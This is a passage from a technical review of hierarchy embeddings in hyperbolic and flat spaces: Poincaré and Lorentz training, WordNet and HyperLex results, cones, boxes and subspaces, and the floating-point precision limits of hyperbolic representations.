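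The factor in step 4 turns ordinary gradient descent into Riemannian gradient descent, which measures slopes and steps by distance in the curved space. For example, if a point has norm 0.9 and the loss is its hyperbolic distance from the centre, the gradient in coordinates has length 2/(1 − 0.81), about 10.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent would move the point by 1.05, past the centre. The rescaling factor is (1 − 0.81)²/4, about 0.009, which reduces the move to 0.0095 and leaves the point at norm 0.8905. This is a hyperbolic step of about 0.1, and the rule gives the same step length anywhere in the ball if the slope per unit of hyperbolic distance is the same.

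The burn-in phase gives points time to find good directions before they move outwards. Bläsius, von der Heydt and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Embeddings for Low-Dimensional Graph Representation*, explain that changing direction is hard later because geodesics bend towards the centre, so moving a point towards a distant neighbour mainly moves it inwards. For two points at the same norm in perpendicular directions, the shortest path starts at 45 degrees from the inward direction when they are very close to the centre, 6 degrees at norm 0.9, and less than 0.06 degrees at norm 0.999. A leaf that starts in the wrong sector therefore has to travel most of the way back to the centre to leave it.

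### The 2017 results

Nickel and Kiela scored the embeddings by how well distances identify each concept's ancestors. For example, the concepts nearest to owl might be, in order, bird, robin, animal and organism, all of which are ancestors except robin.

The rank of an ancestor is one plus the number of non-ancestors ahead of it. Bird has rank 1, while animal and organism both have rank 2 because robin is the only non-ancestor ahead of them. The mean rank is 1.67. Average precision is based on the share of concepts that are ancestors, measured at each ancestor in the list and counting everything up to and including it. Here the shares are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average of this figure over all concepts, and a perfect score is 1.

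The reconstruction test scores the embedding on the same pairs used to train it. The link-prediction test holds some pairs out of training, but none that involve the root or a leaf. Many held-out pairs follow from the remaining ones (if a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism, a bird is an organism), so this test largely measures whether the embedding respects transitivity. Nickel and Kiela compared hyperbolic distance with squared flat distance and with a "translational" flat score, which shifts the first concept in each pair by the same learned vector and so can take the pair's direction into account. Each cell below gives mean rank, then MAP.

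| Test and method | 5 dimensions | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, flat | 3,542 / 0.024 | 2,287 / 0.059 | 1,282 / 0.140 | 1,157 / 0.168 |
| Reconstruction, translational | 206 / 0.517 | 179 / 0.503 | 93 / 0.566 | 91 / 0.565 |
| Reconstruction, Poincaré | 4.9 / 0.823 | 4.0 / 0.851 | 4.0 / 0.860 | 3.8 / 0.870 |
| Link prediction, flat | 3,311 / 0.024 | 2,200 / 0.059 | 351 / 0.286 | 82 / 0.490 |
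| Link prediction, translational | 66 / 0.545 | 57 / 0.554 | 47 / 0.560 | 40 / 0.559 |
| Link prediction, Poincaré | 5.7 / 0.825 | 4.3 / 0.852 | 4.6 / 0.863 | 4.6 / 0.855 |

Five hyperbolic dimensions score much higher than 200 flat ones on both tests, but the flat scores are suspiciously low. For a tree of this size, the volume argument limits flat embeddings only up to about 17 dimensions, so crowding cannot explain a MAP of 0.168 in 200 dimensions. Bansal and Benton obtained far stronger flat baselines in their 2021 replication.

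The same paper reports quite different results on four networks of scientific co-authors. For these, Nickel and Kiela used a different loss, in which the probability of a link falls smoothly as distance passes a chosen threshold. On the network of general relativity researchers, the reconstruction MAP in ten dimensions was 0.990 for hyperbolic space and 0.522 for flat space. In 100 dimensions, the scores were 0.999 and 0.998.

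Nickel and Kiela also tested whether more general words lie closer to the centre, using HyperLex, a set of noun pairs that people have rated for the degree to which one thing is a kind of the other. They scored each pair by the distance between its words, with a heavy penalty if the supposedly more general word lay further from the centre. The five-dimensional WordNet embedding reached a rank correlation of 0.512 with the human ratings, compared with 0.389 for a flat embedding. Țifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea (2018), in *Poincaré GloVe*, object that this score depends on the embedding's position in the ball, which a loss based only on distances does not determine.

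### Ranking ancestors and preserving distances

An embedding that copied the tree metric perfectly would fail these ranking tests. In the small tree of animals, owl is 2 steps from robin but 3 from organism, so robin would rank ahead of organism, even though organism is an ancestor of owl. Training on the transitive closure treats bird and organism alike, as concepts that should be near owl.

De Sa and colleagues show how to stretch a tree so that every concept is closer to all its ancestors than to anything else. They double the length of the edges at each level down, so organism to animal is 1, animal to bird is 2, and bird to owl is 4. Owl is then 7 from organism and 8 from robin. But in a tree as deep as WordNet, the longest edge is over 100,000 times as long as the shortest. A high MAP on the closure is therefore no evidence of low distortion.

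De Sa and colleagues measured the distortion directly on a 344-node evolutionary tree of mosses. Distances in a ten-dimensional Poincaré embedding were off by 59 percent on average. Nickel and Kiela's loss does not require accurate distances, so the embedding was not trained for what this test measures.

### The Lorentz version

The 2017 method moves each point in a straight line through the ball, which matches the geodesic only for short steps. In 2018, Nickel and Kiela moved training to the Lorentz model, where the exponential map follows the geodesic exactly and makes step 5 unnecessary. They find the direction of each step by flipping the sign of the gradient's time coordinate and projecting the result onto the tangent space. The table gives their results for WordNet nouns, with the Poincaré figure before the Lorentz one.

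| Dimensions | Mean rank | MAP | Correlation of norm with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.7 → 22.8 | 0.118 → 0.305 | 0.138 → 0.410 |
| 5 | 4.9 → 3.2 | 0.828 → 0.923 | 0.572 → 0.589 |
| 10 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 0.865 → 0.928 | 0.585 → 0.595 |

Results on WordNet verbs and three other taxonomies were similar, except that the Lorentz version had a very slightly worse mean rank on a medical thesaurus in five dimensions. Both models describe the same space, so the gains come from better training. They are largest in two dimensions, where, according to Nickel and Kiela, training is most likely to get stuck in poor layouts. Several later hyperbolic networks also adopted the Lorentz model, which *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026) attributes to its computational efficiency.

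The last column gives the correlation between radius and depth, which tests whether radius reflects specificity. Depth here is the number of steps up to the root, divided by the sum of that number and the length of the longest path down to a descendant. It is 0 for the root and 1 for every leaf. Because so many leaves are tied, even a perfect layout would have a correlation below 1, so 0.595 is less weak than it looks.

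Nickel and Kiela applied the same method to emails from the energy company Enron, using only the number of messages between each pair of people. Senior executives ended up near the centre, and traders and analysts further out. The norm tracked rank in the company at least as well as common measures of network centrality. That comparison matters because executives exchange mail with many people and the method puts well-connected points near the centre, so the layout alone could make the geometry seem to contribute more than it did.

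### Direct construction and hyperbolic scaling

De Sa and colleagues embedded 74,374 noun concepts from WordNet, joined by 75,834 direct links, without training. They reduced the graph to a tree and used Sarkar's construction to place it in the Poincaré disc, which took about 22 minutes. The two-dimensional embedding had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.989, which they compare with Nickel and Kiela's 0.87 in 200 dimensions. Each coordinate needed between 495 and 2,877 bits of precision, depending on the distortion allowed, whereas standard double precision has 53.

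The two MAP scores probably measure different things. A tree on 74,374 nodes has 74,373 links, so the construction dropped 1,461 of WordNet's links. That is consistent with its score of 0.989 if the score measures how well direct neighbours are found. Ranking all the ancestors would require edges that double in length at each level. Over fifteen levels, their lengths add up to 32,767 times that of the shortest edge, which would take tens of thousands of bits to represent. The 0.989 still shows that two dimensions have room for WordNet's links, and that the poor two-dimensional results of training are not caused by a limit of the space.

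The same paper introduced hyperbolic multidimensional scaling (h-MDS), which starts from a table of all pairwise distances instead of a tree. Written with time coordinates t and space coordinates x, the Lorentz distance formula becomes

cosh dᵢⱼ = tᵢtⱼ − xᵢ · xⱼ.

Taking the cosh of every distance therefore gives a matrix with two parts, one from the time coordinates and one from the space coordinates. If the points are centred so that the sum of all tᵢxᵢ is zero, a standard eigenvalue computation separates them. The single positive eigenvalue corresponds to the time coordinates, and the negative ones give the positions, up to a rotation. When the distances come from hyperbolic space, this recovers the points exactly.

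A tree's distances fit hyperbolic space only approximately, and h-MDS takes the cosh of each distance, which makes small distances hard to recover. The cosh of 2 is 3.8 and the cosh of 30 is about 5 trillion, so small errors in the large entries outweigh the distances between siblings. On the moss tree, h-MDS in ten dimensions had an average distance error of 5 percent but a MAP of 0.471, while the Poincaré embedding had an error of 59 percent but a MAP of 0.777. Sarkar's construction did better than both on both measures, with an error of 0.6 percent and a perfect MAP in two dimensions. De Sa and colleagues give no h-MDS result for WordNet, whose distance table would have 5.5 billion entries.

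Van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, improved the direct construction in more than two dimensions. The construction places a node's children on a sphere around it, and the distortion depends on the smallest angle between any two children. De Sa and colleagues had put the children at corners of a cube inscribed in the sphere. Van Spengler and Mettes instead search numerically for directions that keep each child as far as possible from its nearest sibling, and reuse the result for every node with the same number of neighbours.

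Van Spengler and Mettes's method had a worst-case distortion of 1.07 in ten dimensions on a complete tree with three children per node. Two versions of the 2018 construction had 1.14 and 1.18, and Poincaré embeddings had 169. Van Spengler and Mettes concede that more tuning would help the trained methods, though not enough to catch up. On the moss tree, which has much longer paths, their method's distortion was 9.42 in double precision and 1.06 with 417 bits. These results are for generated and evolutionary trees and do not carry over directly to WordNet, where some concepts have hundreds of children.

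*Hyperbolic distance matrix completion* (2026) starts with only the edge lengths of a tree and fills in the missing hyperbolic distances. The result approaches an exact copy of the tree as the edges grow longer. This guarantee resembles Sarkar's, but it is not limited to two dimensions.

### Word vectors learned from text

WordNet covers only the words its editors included, so several groups have tried to learn hyperbolic word vectors from plain text. According to *Hyperbolic Centroid Calculations for Text Classification* (2022), Dhingra and colleagues embedded a graph of which words occur near each other in Text8, a small text collection. Țifrea and colleagues criticised this and other early attempts, saying that some were uncompetitive in high dimensions, others were trained on too little text, and others had not shown a benefit for one-way relations such as hypernymy.

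Their own method adapts GloVe, which learns flat vectors by fitting

wᵢ · w̃ₖ + bᵢ + b̃ₖ = log Xᵢₖ,

where Xᵢₖ counts how often word k occurs near word i, w and w̃ are vectors for a word and for its neighbours, and each b is a number learned for one word. Poincaré GloVe replaces the dot product with minus a function of hyperbolic distance. The function can be the square, but cosh² sometimes worked better, for reasons that Țifrea and colleagues leave open. They report better results than flat GloVe on judging word similarity and on analogies such as king is to man as queen is to woman, as well as the best accuracy then achieved without labelled data on WBLESS, a hypernymy test.

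The hypernymy result relies on the assumption that frequent words are more general than rare ones. Distances alone do not determine which direction in the space is more general, so Țifrea and colleagues set it by treating the 5,000 most frequent words in a 50,000-word vocabulary as general and the 5,000 least frequent as specific. The resulting score may partly measure which word is more common. They also tried using 400 general and 400 specific words from WordNet, which avoids the assumption but brings back some of the supervision.

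Flat GloVe can in principle represent the same similarities. In *Graph Embedding with Shifted Inner Product Similarity and Its Improved Approximation Capability*, Okuno, Kim and Shimodaira (2019) proved that a dot product plus one extra number per item can approximate minus the Poincaré distance as closely as desired, given enough dimensions. GloVe's formula already has that form. Any advantage of the hyperbolic version must therefore come from needing fewer dimensions or easier training. Bläsius and colleagues use a similar idea for networks. They give each node a position in flat space and a weight, then divide distances by a power of the two nodes' weights so that heavy nodes are close to many others. Their method runs orders of magnitude faster than Poincaré embeddings.

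## How can geometry record that one concept includes another?

Every motorcycle is a vehicle, but not every vehicle is a motorcycle. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate how far one thing is a type of another. "Motorcycle is a type of vehicle" averaged 9.85 out of 10, and the reverse averaged 1.09. Distance cannot record this difference because it is the same in both directions, and Nickel and Kiela's penalty based on radius helps only if general concepts have ended up near the centre. Other methods build the direction into the representation by giving each concept a region of space, so that one concept includes another if its region contains the other's.

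### Partial orders

Write a ≼ b for "every a is a b". The relation ≼ is a partial order if it meets three conditions:

- every a ≼ a (reflexivity);
- if a ≼ b and b ≼ a, then a and b are the same (antisymmetry);
- if a ≼ b and b ≼ c, then a ≼ c (transitivity).

The order is partial because some pairs of concepts are not ordered. Dog ≼ animal and owl ≼ animal, but neither dog ≼ owl nor owl ≼ dog holds. A partial order also allows a concept to have several parents, so WordNet's "is a" relation qualifies even though it is not a tree. Containment between regions meets all three conditions for a partial order, provided different concepts have different regions.

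A partial order does not specify whether two concepts overlap when neither includes the other. Canine and domestic animal are unordered in this way, as are dog and owl, but dogs are both canines and domestic animals, while nothing is both a dog and an owl. The methods differ considerably in how well they capture whether such concepts overlap.

### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, give each concept a point in flat space with non-negative coordinates. They count x ≼ y as true when every coordinate of x is at least as large as the same coordinate of y. For example, put animal at (1, 1), dog at (2, 3) and owl at (3, 2). The penalty for violating x ≼ y is

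E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²,

with the maximum taken coordinate by coordinate. "A dog is an animal" has a penalty of 0, "an animal is a dog" has 1² + 2² = 5, and "a dog is an owl" has 1. Training pushes the penalty towards 0 for true pairs and above a fixed margin for false ones, which Vendrov and colleagues make by replacing one concept in a true pair at random.

The coordinates in the example come from a method that works for any tree. Starting at the root, we walk through the tree, finishing each branch before starting the next, and number the nodes in the order we first visit them. We then repeat the walk with the branches in reverse order and use each node's two numbers as its coordinates. An ancestor comes before its descendants on both walks, while two nodes on separate branches appear in opposite orders. A flat plane can therefore record the order of any tree exactly, even a tree whose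 distances it badly distorts.

Order embeddings cannot represent two concepts as disjoint, because each concept's region consists of all points with coordinates at least as large as its own, and any two such regions overlap. The regions for dog and owl, for example, share every point whose coordinates are both at least 3. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Shadow Cones* that "canine" and "feline" therefore cannot be non-overlapping categories. The embedding can still show that neither category includes the other, but not that they have no members in common.

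This matters once the regions stand for probabilities. In an extension by Lai and Hockenmaier, a concept's probability is e raised to minus the sum of its coordinates. In the example, a random thing has a 0.7 percent chance of being a dog, but a thing known to be an owl has a 37 percent chance. Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018) prove in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* that in this model, and a broad class of similar models, knowing that a thing belongs to one concept can never make it less likely to belong to another.

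A concept can have several parents. Dog, for example, only needs coordinates at least as large as those of both canine and domestic animal. The intersection of two regions is a region of the same kind, found by taking the larger value of each coordinate, but no region of this kind represents "not a dog".

### Entailment cones

Ganea and colleagues replaced these regions with cones in the Poincaré ball. The cone of a point x opens away from the centre, and its half-aperture, the angle between its axis and its side, is

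ψ(x) = arcsin( K(1 − ‖x‖²)/‖x‖ ),

where K is a constant. A point y belongs to the cone if the geodesic from x to y leaves x within ψ(x) of the outward direction. With K = 0.1, the half-aperture is 18 degrees at norm 0.3 and 1.2 degrees at norm 0.9. Suppose animal is at norm 0.3, with dog and owl at norm 0.9, five degrees to either side of animal's direction. Seen from animal, each lies 9.3 degrees off the axis and so inside the cone. The cones of dog and owl are too narrow to meet.

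Yu and colleagues explain the formula with a lamp. Put a ball-shaped lamp of hyperbolic radius R at the centre. A point y is in the cone of x if x blocks some part of the lamp from y, so that the geodesic from y through x goes on to hit the lamp. For x at hyperbolic distance d from the centre, this gives

sin ψ = sinh R / sinh d,

which is the formula of Ganea and colleagues with sinh R = 2K. Cones narrow away from the centre because the lamp looks smaller from further away. There are no cones inside the lamp, which leaves a hole of radius 0.099 in the ball when K = 0.1.

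The lamp also shows why cones nest. Suppose dog is in animal's cone and poodle is in dog's. Extend the geodesic from dog through animal until it hits the lamp at a point s, and the one from poodle through dog until it hits the lamp at s′. In the triangle with corners poodle, s and s′, dog lies on the side from poodle to s′, and animal lies between dog and s, so animal is inside the triangle. The geodesic from poodle through animal then leaves the triangle through the side joining s and s′. That side is inside the lamp because a ball is convex, so poodle is in animal's cone.

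This argument doesn't require negative curvature, and Ganea and colleagues also derive cones for flat space, with sin ψ = K/‖x‖. Negative curvature gives the cones more room. To fit a tree in which every node has b children, flat cones must be about b times as far from the origin at each level as at the previous one, whereas hyperbolic cones need only a constant extra distance per level.

Cones can represent disjoint concepts, and "dog" can have two parents if its point lies where their cones overlap. But the overlap of two cones is generally not a cone, and neither is the region outside a cone, so no point represents an intersection or a negation. A cone with its tip close to the light source covers almost half of the space and so excludes little. Some vision-language models have the same problem.

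### Box embeddings

Vilnis and colleagues use boxes in flat space with sides parallel to the axes. Each box has a lowest and a highest corner, so it takes two numbers per dimension. If the whole space has volume 1, the volume of a box is the probability that a random thing belongs to the concept. The probability that a dog is an animal is then

P(animal | dog) = Vol(dog ∩ animal) / Vol(dog).

Suppose the animal box runs from 0 to 0.8 on the first axis and from 0 to 0.5 on the second, for a volume of 0.40. Inside it are a dog box of volume 0.06 and an owl box of volume 0.04, which don't touch each other. The boxes then represent that every dog is an animal, 15 percent of animals are dogs, and no owl is a dog.

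The overlap of two boxes is another box, so "canine and domestic animal" has a region that can contain dog. The outside of a box is not a box, but subtraction still gives its probability. For example, the probability of an animal that is not a dog is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. Vilnis and colleagues add that taxonomies rarely need true complements. Even "mortal" and "immortal" don't cover everything, since a colour is neither.

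Hard edges make boxes difficult to train. If the dog box starts outside the animal box, their overlap is zero and stays zero when either box moves slightly, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. *Modeling Fine-Grained Entity Types with Box Embeddings* (2021) notes that boxes lying completely inside others cause similar trouble. One remedy, which the software library *Box Embeddings* (2021) includes, replaces each side length s, negative when the boxes miss each other, with

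T log(1 + e^(s/T)),

where T sets the amount of softening. This is close to s for long sides and slightly above zero for negative ones. Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, go further and treat the corners themselves as random, with a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. Every corner then affects the expected overlap and receives a training signal.

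Dasgupta and colleagues point out that boxes can represent any tree in one dimension, as intervals nested inside intervals, but this layout is hard to find through training. They evaluated one-dimensional boxes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if every correct answer is ranked first. On a tree of 40 nodes, Gumbel boxes scored 0.971 and the earlier softened boxes 0.691. On a random tree of 3,000 nodes, Gumbel boxes scored only 0.058.

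### Subspace embeddings

*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) represents each concept as a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin of flat space. More general concepts have subspaces with more dimensions. In three-dimensional space, dog could be the first axis, owl the second, and animal the plane containing both.

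Each subspace has a projection matrix P, which drops a vector perpendicularly onto it. The trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the subspace's dimension. The score for "a is a b" is

Tr(PₐP_b) / Tr(Pₐ).

This measure of inclusion is 1 for "a dog is an animal", 1/2 for "an animal is a dog" and 0 for "a dog is an owl". Because a whole number of dimensions cannot change gradually in training, Moreira and colleagues give each direction a weight of σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is its learned strength and λ is 0.2. A direction of strength 1 counts as 0.83 of a dimension, and one of strength 0.1 counts as 0.05. After training on WordNet, the sum of a noun's weights had a rank correlation of 0.68 with its place in the taxonomy, so dimension can represent a concept's generality instead of radius.

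Each logical connective corresponds to an operation on subspaces. The intersection of two subspaces is a subspace, so dog can lie in both canine and domestic animal. "Not a dog" is everything perpendicular to dog, which here is a plane that contains owl. These operations match ordinary logic only when the subspaces are suitably aligned. For example, a cat on the diagonal between dog and owl would score one half as a dog and only one half as "not a dog". A 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 mutually perpendicular concepts, so WordNet's tens of thousands of unrelated nouns cannot all score 0 against one another.

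Negation nevertheless worked well on sentences. Moreira and colleagues built 600 combined statements, such as one description joined with the negation of another, and tested how well each method could tell whether a given sentence implied them. On statements with a negation, subspaces scored between 90 and 96, where 50 is chance. Ordinary sentence vectors, with negation done by subtraction, scored between 49 and 69.

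### Results on WordNet and HyperLex

Ganea and colleagues designed the test that allows the widest comparison. The training data always include WordNet's direct links, plus a varying share of the indirect ones, such as owl to animal. The model must then identify held-out indirect links mixed with ten times as many false pairs. The F1 score combines the share of accepted pairs that are true links with the share of true links found. Accepting every pair would score about 17 percent. The first four rows come from Ganea and colleagues, the boxes from Dasgupta and colleagues, and the last two rows from Moreira and colleagues, whose data split differs slightly.

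| Method | Space | Numbers per concept | F1, no indirect links | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré embeddings | hyperbolic | 10 | 28.9 | 71.4 | 85.3 |
| Order embeddings | flat | 10 | 43.0 | 69.7 | 84.1 |
| Flat cones | flat | 10 | 31.3 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| Hyperbolic cones | hyperbolic | 10 | 32.2 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Gumbel boxes | flat | 10 | 51.2 | – | – |
| Shadow cones | hyperbolic | 10 | 52.2 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
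| Subspaces | flat | 16,384 | 53.4 | 94.3 | 95.5 |

A penalty on oversized boxes raises the Gumbel boxes' score to 62.6, the best in their column. The shadow cones are Yu and colleagues' version with the light source infinitely far away, which removes the hole at the centre. Subspaces do well but use over 1,600 times as many numbers as the other methods. Moreira and colleagues could compress them up to fourfold with little loss.

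A program that chained the direct links together would score 100 percent in every column, because every held-out link follows from them. The test therefore measures how well training fits a known order into the space, not whether it can uncover links that don't already follow from the direct ones. Vendrov and colleagues used a harder split that can also withhold direct links. On this split, chaining classifies 88.2 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 90.6 percent for order embeddings and 92.2 percent for boxes, both in 50 flat dimensions. Order embeddings drop to 84.2 percent when a symmetric similarity replaces the order penalty.

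HyperLex tests agreement with human judgement instead. It contains 2,616 word pairs, 2,163 of them nouns. At least ten people rated each pair, and their ratings correlate at about 0.85. On the nouns, Moreira and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.683 for subspaces in 128 dimensions, compared with 0.512 for Nickel and Kiela's five-dimensional Poincaré embedding. In *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings*, Athiwaratkun and Wilson (2018) represent concepts as bell-shaped probability clouds in 50-dimensional flat space, with wide clouds for general concepts and narrow ones for specific concepts. They reached 0.590, and also cite 0.686 for LEAR, a method that starts from word vectors trained on large amounts of text.

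The sizes differ too much for these scores to show that flat space is better. Training also matters a great deal. An earlier attempt with the same kind of clouds scored 0.192, and order embeddings scored 0.195. But boxes, clouds and subspaces all capture hypernymy in flat space, so success at hypernymy is not by itself evidence for hyperbolic geometry.

Better evidence comes from comparing flat and hyperbolic versions of one method at the same size, as Ganea and colleagues did with their cones. With half of the indirect links in training, the hyperbolic version scored 94.4 and the flat version 81.6. But the hyperbolic cones started from a trained Poincaré embedding, and the flat cones from a flat one. When both started from the Poincaré embedding, the flat cones did as well as the hyperbolic ones, so the curved space had helped to find a good starting layout but wasn't needed for the cones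 themselves.

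## How far does computer arithmetic limit hyperbolic embeddings?

In Sarkar's construction, the leaves of a ten-level binary tree lie so near the edge of the Poincaré disc that their norms differ from 1 by less than 10⁻⁶¹. Such a norm has at least 61 nines after the decimal point, but a standard 64-bit number has only 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The computer therefore rounds the norms to exactly 1, which puts the leaves on the edge of the disc, outside hyperbolic space. The same format can store 10⁻⁶¹ itself accurately, because it stores a number's scale separately from its digits.

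### Where each model fails

A point at distance r from the centre of the ball has norm tanh(r/2), which is nearly 1 − 2e^(−r) for large r. The largest 64-bit floating-point number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁵³. Setting 2e^(−r) equal to 2⁻⁵³ gives r = 54 ln 2, or about 37.4. In *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*, Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022) put the limit at about 38. They call it a hard limit because points beyond it round to the edge of the ball, where they have no usable distance to any other point.

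Accuracy suffers well before that. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are 2⁻⁵³ apart, and the ball's metric stretches lengths there by a factor of about e^r/2. The hyperbolic distance between neighbouring norms is therefore 0.0006 at r = 30 and 0.09 at r = 35.

The Lorentz model instead loses precision because its coordinates grow large. A point at distance r has time coordinate cosh r and space coordinates of length sinh r. Their squares are both about e^(2r)/4 and differ by exactly 1. At r ≈ 19 the squares pass 2⁵³. Beyond that, 64-bit floating-point numbers are at least 2 apart, so rounding loses the difference of 1. Mishne and colleagues call this limit soft, because the space coordinates are still ordinary floating-point numbers and some calculations can continue.

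Computing the distance between two points involves the same subtraction, so it fails at about the same radius, sometimes without warning. Bdeir and Landwehr (2026), in *Rethinking the Fully Hyperbolic Vision Transformer in Polar Coordinates*, describe a routine training step that should move a point inwards from radius 8 to 7.985. In 32-bit arithmetic, the subtraction returns 0.75 instead of about 1.03, and the point moves outwards to 8.14. At radius 9, the same step returns NaN ("not a number"), an error value that spreads through later calculations.

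The table gives approximate limits for common number formats. The Lorentz column uses Bdeir and Landwehr's formula, ½ ln(1/ε) with ε = 2^(−bits). At this limit, the error in a distance of about 1 becomes as large as the distance itself.

| Format | Significant bits | Ball: last radius before the edge | Lorentz: distances become meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 37.4 | 18.4 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 17.3 | 8.3 |
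| 16-bit (float16) | 11 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

These radii are dimensionless, so changing the curvature parameter c does not extend them. *sHGCN* (2025) states that in float16, any tangent vector longer than 5 lands on the edge of the ball. That length corresponds to a distance of 10 in the convention of Ganea and colleagues, which doubles lengths.

Overflow is a different failure that occurs much further from the origin. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cosh and sinh exceed the largest 64-bit floating-point number once their argument reaches about 709. To prevent this, it shrinks the learning rate before computing any hyperbolic quantity.

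Published results conflict on whether the Lorentz model's soft limit is the lesser problem. *GGBall* (2025) reports a test that maps vectors into hyperbolic space and back. In 64 dimensions, the error was about 10⁻¹⁵ for the ball but averaged nearly 3,000 for the Lorentz model. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in eight dimensions with their software library, *hyperbolix*, and its Lorentz code stayed accurate for vectors up to length 20. Neither model's limit depends directly on the number of dimensions, but random vectors tend to get longer as coordinates are added. The large error in 64 dimensions may therefore be due to a larger radius, or to a weaker implementation.

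### Training near the edge

According to Mishne and colleagues, training cannot use the outer half of the ball's range. Suppose a point has norm 1 − 10⁻ᵏ and the loss has a slope of 1 in the ball's coordinates. Riemannian gradient descent multiplies that slope by about 10⁻²ᵏ. At k = 8, a distance of 19 from the centre, the step is 10⁻¹⁶ and is lost to rounding when added to a number near 1. In Lorentz coordinates, the same step changes a number of size 10⁸ by about 1, which is well within 64-bit precision.

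This argument depends on the loss. If the loss keeps a slope of 1 in the ball's coordinates, it gets exponentially flatter per unit of hyperbolic distance. If the loss is hyperbolic distance itself, its slope in coordinates grows like 10ᵏ, so the step is about 10⁻ᵏ, which the computer can record almost all the way to the edge.

Mishne and colleagues also trained two-dimensional tree embeddings in both models. On one tree, the ball embedding reached a diameter of only 4.9, with a worst-case distortion of 4.05, while the Lorentz embedding reached a diameter of 10.2, with a worst-case distortion of 2.45. Rounding is an unlikely cause of the ball's worse result, since a diameter of 4.9 is far below the ball's limit. Mishne and colleagues prove that both models would take identical steps in exact arithmetic, so the gap presumably comes from some other difference in the implementation.

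Neural networks have a related problem, because many of them compute flat features first and then map them into the ball. *Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers* (2021) reports that training pushes the mapped points towards the edge, where almost no gradient gets back to the flat layers. Mishne and colleagues consider this account incomplete, because the slope of the exponential map cancels one of the two factors that shrink the gradient. At norm 0.99999, the gradient therefore falls by a factor of about 10⁵ instead of 10¹⁰, which is still a severe loss.

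### Depth, branching and dimension

De Sa and colleagues show that no change of coordinates removes the need for extra digits. With b bits, a computer can distinguish 2ᵇ points. For every location in a ball of radius r to be within a fixed tolerance of one of these points, the number of points must grow with the ball's volume. In flat space, the number of bits therefore grows with the logarithm of r. In n-dimensional hyperbolic space, the volume grows like e^((n−1)r), so each extra unit of radius requires another 1.44(n − 1) bits, or roughly 1.44 per coordinate.

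For a tree whose longest path has ℓ edges and whose nodes have up to D neighbours, Sarkar's construction in two dimensions reaches a distortion of 1 + ε with a number of bits per coordinate of order

(ℓ/ε) log D.

De Sa and colleagues prove that some trees need this many bits in any two-dimensional layout. Their example is a root with D long chains hanging from it. The number of bits therefore grows faster with depth than with branching. Doubling the depth doubles the total, while doubling the branching adds only a fixed amount per level.

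Extra dimensions reduce the number of bits that branching requires. They give a node's children more directions to spread out in, so shorter edges keep the subtrees apart, and the log D in the formula becomes (log D)/n. The gain stops at about n = ln D + 1, because a large set of directions always includes two that are little more than a right angle apart. Beyond that point, the number of bits is of order ℓ/ε however many dimensions one adds. De Sa and colleagues say that WordNet, which is bushy and fairly shallow, needs almost 500 bits in two dimensions but only 32 in ten.

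The much smaller evolutionary tree of mosses is a harder case. Its longest path has 30 edges, and no node has more than 16 neighbours. For a distortion of 1.1 in two dimensions, De Sa and colleagues used edges of length 55. If the root is at one end of the longest path, the other end lies 30 × 55 = 1,650 from the centre, and representing that point takes 1,650/ln 2, or about 2,380 bits. They report 2,361. Allowing a distortion of 2 shortens the edges to 10 and reduces the requirement to 412 bits.

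With 64-bit numbers, the ball has a usable radius of 37 units, which allows about 1.25 for each of the path's 30 edges. Moving the root to the middle of the path doubles that to 2.5. But the formula for Sarkar's edge length gives no guarantee for this tree until the edges exceed 4.6. Using ten dimensions helps only a little, since the benefit stops at about four dimensions. Van Spengler and Mettes still had high distortion in ten dimensions with 64-bit numbers.

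### Clipping

The cheapest remedy is to keep points away from the edge. Many programs cap the norm in the ball at (1 − 10⁻⁵)/√c, a dimensionless radius of 12.2. This prevents division by zero but still lets gradients become tiny. Feature clipping works earlier, on the flat vector x before the exponential map. In the form that *Hyperbolic Vision Transformers* (2022) gives, it replaces x with

min(1, R/‖x‖) x,

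which shortens any vector longer than R to length R and leaves the others alone. With R = 1 and c = 1, and lengths doubled as in Ganea and colleagues' convention, every point stays within 2 of the centre.

*Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers* found that clipping points to a smaller region did not harm accuracy and improved embeddings of word hierarchies. Bdeir and Landwehr object that limiting the radius gives up the region that motivates using hyperbolic geometry. Both can be right, because if a classifier loses no accuracy when all its points move close to the centre, its accuracy probably did not depend on the exponential growth of space further out.

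### Better coordinates and formulas

Mishne and colleagues instead store each point as a Euclidean vector z, whose length is the point's distance from the centre, and convert it to hyperbolic coordinates only when needed. Gradient descent then updates z, which can be any length, so there is no boundary to hit. On the tree described above, this gave a worst-case distortion of 2.32, slightly lower than the Lorentz model's 2.45.

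With this method, steps of the same size in z can move the point very different distances. At radius 10, a step of 0.01 in z moves the point 0.01 if it goes straight outwards, but 4.8 if it goes sideways. The volume argument rules out Mishne and colleagues' claim that z can represent any point without numerical limits. A vector of 64-bit numbers fixes a direction to about one part in 10¹⁶, and at radius 37 an error of that size moves the point sideways by about one unit.

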